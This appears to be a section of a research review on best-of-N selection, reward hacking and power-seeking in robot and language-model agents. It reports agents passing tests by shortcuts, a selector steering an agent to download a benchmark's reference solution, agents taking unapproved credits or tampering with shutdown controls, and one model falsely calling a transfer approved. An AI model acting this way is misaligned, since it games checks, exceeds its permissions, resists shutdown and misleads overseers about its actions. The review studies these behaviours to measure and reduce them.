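Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test on an agent in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers usually train such models on demonstrations, so π0.5 is fairly close to an imitation policy. In the study, it controls a simulated arm that has to, for example, put an apple on a plate without hitting an obstacle or a simulated human hand. The 60 test cases are 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty.

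The chooser selects short stretches of movement instead of whole rollouts. The policy proposes N action sequences, and a verifier runs each one five steps ahead in a physics simulator. It gives equal weight to a task progress score and a safety score that drops with every predicted violation. The arm then carries out five steps of the best sequence, and the cycle repeats up to 40 times.

Khattar and colleagues put errors into the verifier but did not change the policy or the real environment. One faulty verifier randomly misplaced objects by about 10 cm. In the other two, the simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. They compared these with a perfect verifier, which simulated the environment exactly. Each result below comes from 600 episodes, and the last two columns give the best result from a softer selection rule.

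| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation | Safe completion, soft selection | Violations, soft selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% | – | – |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% | – | – |
| Misplaced objects | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% | 7.2% |

With results pooled over the three faulty verifiers, selection reduced violations from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% for the perfect verifier. The verifiers' errors therefore removed most of the safety benefit.

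In some groups of tasks, a larger N made results worse. On the hardest human-safety tasks, when the simulated arm was too strong, violations rose from 10% to 18% between N = 30 and N = 75, and safe completion fell from 82% to 70%. The rise in violations was only four episodes in 50, and Khattar and colleagues chose the group after seeing the results. But violations rose similarly, from 13% to 20%, in a larger set of runs with 90 episodes at each N, while the perfect verifier's safe completion stayed above 80%. A second group, on obstacle avoidance, showed a weaker effect in the larger set.

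Results on single tasks varied even more, though each task had only ten episodes at each N. When the verifier misplaced objects, the robot succeeded at handing over a soda can in 50% of episodes at N = 5 but only 10% at N = 75, without any violations. When the simulated arm was too weak, the robot placed a banana successfully every time, but violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50.

Khattar and colleagues credit Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with the idea that quality can first rise and then fall as N grows. The 2023 paper found this pattern when an imperfect reward model chose among a language model's responses. On the human-safety tasks in the robot study, the average predicted score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so the drop in safety doesn't by itself show that the chooser was selecting actions with inflated scores. Inflation is clearer in a frying-pan task, where the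 predicted score of the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75, while their true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

### Violations that the verifier doesn't predict

A chooser can select an unsafe action even when the verifier predicts the violation, because good progress on the task can outweigh the safety penalty. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice, and it can happen even with a perfect verifier. In a missed unsafe choice, the verifier fails to predict the violation.

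To isolate the missed choices, they took saved batches of 75 candidates from the verifier that misplaced objects. In each batch, they discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the one with the best task score from the rest, so any unsafe action they picked was one whose violation had not been predicted. This rule picked 95 unsafe actions when choosing from only the first five candidates in each batch, and 161 when choosing from all 75.

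Part of that increase may come from the way they counted. They left out 268 decisions where the rule found nothing that looked safe among five candidates, but with 75 candidates it always found something. However, missed choices also rose with N in separate runs with the other two faulty verifiers, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

Missed choices can increase even as total violations decrease. A larger batch makes it easier to avoid the violations that the verifier predicts, so a growing share of the remaining violations are ones it can't predict. A stricter safety filter that relied on the same predictions wouldn't catch them.

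The same problem occurs in language models when one model filters responses for safety and another ranks those that pass. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) tested this arrangement in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* on 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests, using a separate classifier to judge which responses were actually unsafe. When one reward model ranked the responses, the unsafe share of those selected rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256. With another reward model and the same candidates and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

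In only 1.6% of selections at N = 256 was the chosen response unsafe because no safe response had passed the filter. In the other unsafe selections, a safe response had passed, but an unsafe one scored higher. So whether more samples will help depends on both the filter's error rate and how the reward model ranks the unsafe responses that pass the filter.

### Softer and more pessimistic selection

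If the top score in a large batch is often an overestimate, a chooser might do better by not always taking it. Khattar and colleagues tried drawing a candidate at random, with probabilities

$$p_i \propto e^{\beta \hat{R}_i/\sigma},$$

where $\hat{R}_i$ is the candidate's predicted score and $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores within a batch. This is the Boltzmann-rational rule applied to a sampled batch. A $\beta$ of 0 gives a random pick, and a very large $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-N.

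Soft selection improved both measures for all three faulty verifiers, but the best $\beta$ ranged from 2 to 16, and Khattar and colleagues found it on the same cases they used for the comparison. A designer who doesn't know what is wrong with the verifier wouldn't know which value to use. With the arm too weak, soft selection even reached a higher rate of safe completion than ordinary best-of-N with a perfect verifier. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a real difference is plausible because even a perfect five-step prediction can favour a movement that causes trouble later.

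Refitting the weights on safety and progress gave less consistent results. On the human-safety tasks where a large N had done harm, the new weights gave 43 safe completions in 50 episodes, compared with 34 for soft selection with the old weights. But over all the held-out cases where the arm was too weak, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. For the verifier that misplaced objects, refitting gave the safety score a weight of zero, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

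Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual responses, since a reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract its error from the score. They tested the method on text answers to reasoning problems. Each cell below gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

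| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on all three benchmarks, although Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, selecting the most typical response without using the reward model worked best.

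For an agent, a penalty like this would shift selection towards what the imitation policy usually does. It should make a rare rollout that copies a password less likely to be selected, provided the network rates that rollout as unusual. Like the pessimistic imitator, it would also make rare successes harder to find.

Wachi and colleagues tested a different kind of pessimism, which limits how strongly selection can concentrate on a few responses. It kept the unsafe rate lower when the reward model ranked unsafe responses too highly. With the better reward model, however, it lost some of the benefit of a good ranking and selected unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

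### Terminal agents with a stronger selector

Bhandari and colleagues found much less evidence of problems in their turn-level experiment. A weaker model proposed four or eight commands per turn, and a stronger model picked one. The selector received the task, the full history and the proposed commands, but not the reasoning behind them. Each setting covered 89 tasks, with four attempts at each.

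With Qwen3.6-35B proposing the commands, the pass rate rose from 47.5% without selection to 52.8% with four candidates and 55.2% with eight. With the larger K2-Horizon-375B, it rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates and was 76.7% with eight, a drop small enough to be due to chance. These figures are averages over two selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. With selection, the agents and selectors together produced between 3.6 and 8.7 times as much text as an agent working alone.

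A selector that looks for progress might favour shortcuts that pass the tests without solving the task. Bhandari and colleagues gave a language model access to the tests and the reference solutions and had it inspect all 2,300 passing attempts for such shortcuts.

| Candidates per turn | Passing attempts | Flagged as reward hacking | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 931 | 9 | 1.0% |
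| 8 | 939 | 4 | 0.4% |

No setting differed significantly from its baseline. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest change in either direction, but they rule out an increase close to the eightfold one that the theory allows for a single choice among eight.

In most of the flagged attempts, the agent exploited something in its environment. In three, it restored a corrected file from the project's version history instead of fixing the fault. In three others, the program quit early so that it never reached the code that would have crashed.

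On one task, mteb-retrieve, the selector itself led the agent to a shortcut. At turn 21 it picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public repository, on the grounds that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns it kept picking commands that each looked like progress, and these downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. This was the only one of the 1,870 passing attempts with selection in which the agent retrieved the benchmark's own solution.

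The robot and terminal results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. The robot's chooser maximised a numerical score with known errors, over as many as 75 candidates. The terminal agents' selector had no access to the hidden tests, so it could favour a shortcut only by mistaking it for honest work. The inspection also left out failed attempts, so if the selector wrongly chose a worthless command and the attempt then failed, that attempt counted as an ordinary failure.

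### Exploiting a score and keeping options open

Reward hacking is a gap between the score and what the designers wanted. Khattar and colleagues could measure it by scoring each selected action with both the faulty verifier and the exact simulator. Option preservation concerns what the agent can still do after a rollout, so measuring it means checking which accounts, resources and controls remain within the agent's reach.

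The chooser can act on a false score without the agent gaining anything it can use later. This happens when the robot hits a hand because the verifier misjudged the hand's position, or when a program quits early to avoid a crash. A perfectly accurate score might also reward an agent for gaining something it can use later, such as a database backup. False scores and such gains occur together when cheating requires extra access.

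A more accurate score therefore fixes only one of the two problems. If extra access helps to finish the task, selecting by an accurate measure of success will still favour the rollouts that take it. The perfect verifier halved the robot's violations because the score included them, and reducing unneeded access would require a score that includes that too.

Experiments also need to count different kinds of option-preserving behaviour separately. Turner and colleagues classify shutdown avoidance as power-seeking, and Thorstad points out that they suggest, with little argument, that an agent that avoids shutdown will go on to accumulate resources. An experiment that found only shutdown avoidance would leave the claim about resources untested.

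### The missing experiment and its nearest relatives

A short literature search found no study that varies N and measures whether the selected rollouts acquire resources, avoid shutdown or otherwise preserve options, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from Bhandari and colleagues, who used a language model to check rollouts on 36 hard tasks for risky actions taken without explicit approval. Under selection, the share of rollouts with such actions fell from 10% to 3% for Qwen3.6-35B and rose from 3% to 4% for K2-Horizon-375B, but neither change was statistically significant. Risky actions also don't necessarily give the agent lasting access.

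In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured power-seeking and self-preservation over large samples, but with no selector choosing among the model's answers. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under up to 90,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a particular job, and recorded the highest probability of a power-seeking or self-preserving answer under any prompt. Using at most 1,000 prompts, they forecast this maximum for the larger samples with an average error of about five percentage points. Their work helps estimate base rates, because the rate in the worst situation may be far above the average.

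Text adventure games provide some evidence that scores and power can increase together. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ten games from a benchmark that labels how each scene affects money, physical power, well-being and social influence. An agent trained to earn game points had a total power score of 163.7, and a language model not trained on the games scored 101, on a scale where an agent that acts at random scores 100.

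Without retraining the agent, Mujtaba and colleagues then gave half the weight in its choice of actions to classifiers that recognise harmful or power-seeking actions. Its power score fell to 96.4, and its share of the available game points fell from 29.7% to 15.6%. Ranking rollouts by points in these games would therefore probably select rollouts with more power-seeking than average. Mujtaba and colleagues did not test this, as their agent always chose from the game's list of actions.

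*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) has the best material for the missing experiment. It tests ten language models on seven office-style tasks at a terminal, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent can cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without approval. In another, it can tamper with the controls that are about to shut down its machine. The benchmark records separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it used the shortcut.

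Agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those 86. The rate depended heavily on whether the shortcut was needed. Agents used it in 4 of 210 runs when the rules forbade it and the official procedure worked, and in 37 of 210 when the official procedure was blocked. Telling the agents that the task was critically important made no difference.

These runs involved no selection, but they show where it would matter. When the official procedure was available, agents completed 98.9% of the runs, nearly always by following it. A selector that scored only completion would give nearly all of these runs the same score, so it would select shortcuts about as often as the agents took them.

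When the official procedure was blocked, agents could complete the task only by taking the shortcut, and they did so in 12% of runs. The same chooser would select a shortcut run whenever the batch contained a completed run. If every model and task had the same 12% completion rate, that would happen in 72% of batches of ten. The actual figure would be lower, because a few models and tasks account for most of the shortcuts.

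A chooser that relied on the agents' own reports might not notice unauthorised actions. For example, one Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer of credits as approved by the finance department.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues have published the records of their runs, three for each combination of model, task and condition. Anyone could use them to simulate best-of-3 under different scoring rules and count the shortcuts among the selected runs. Testing a larger N would require new runs.
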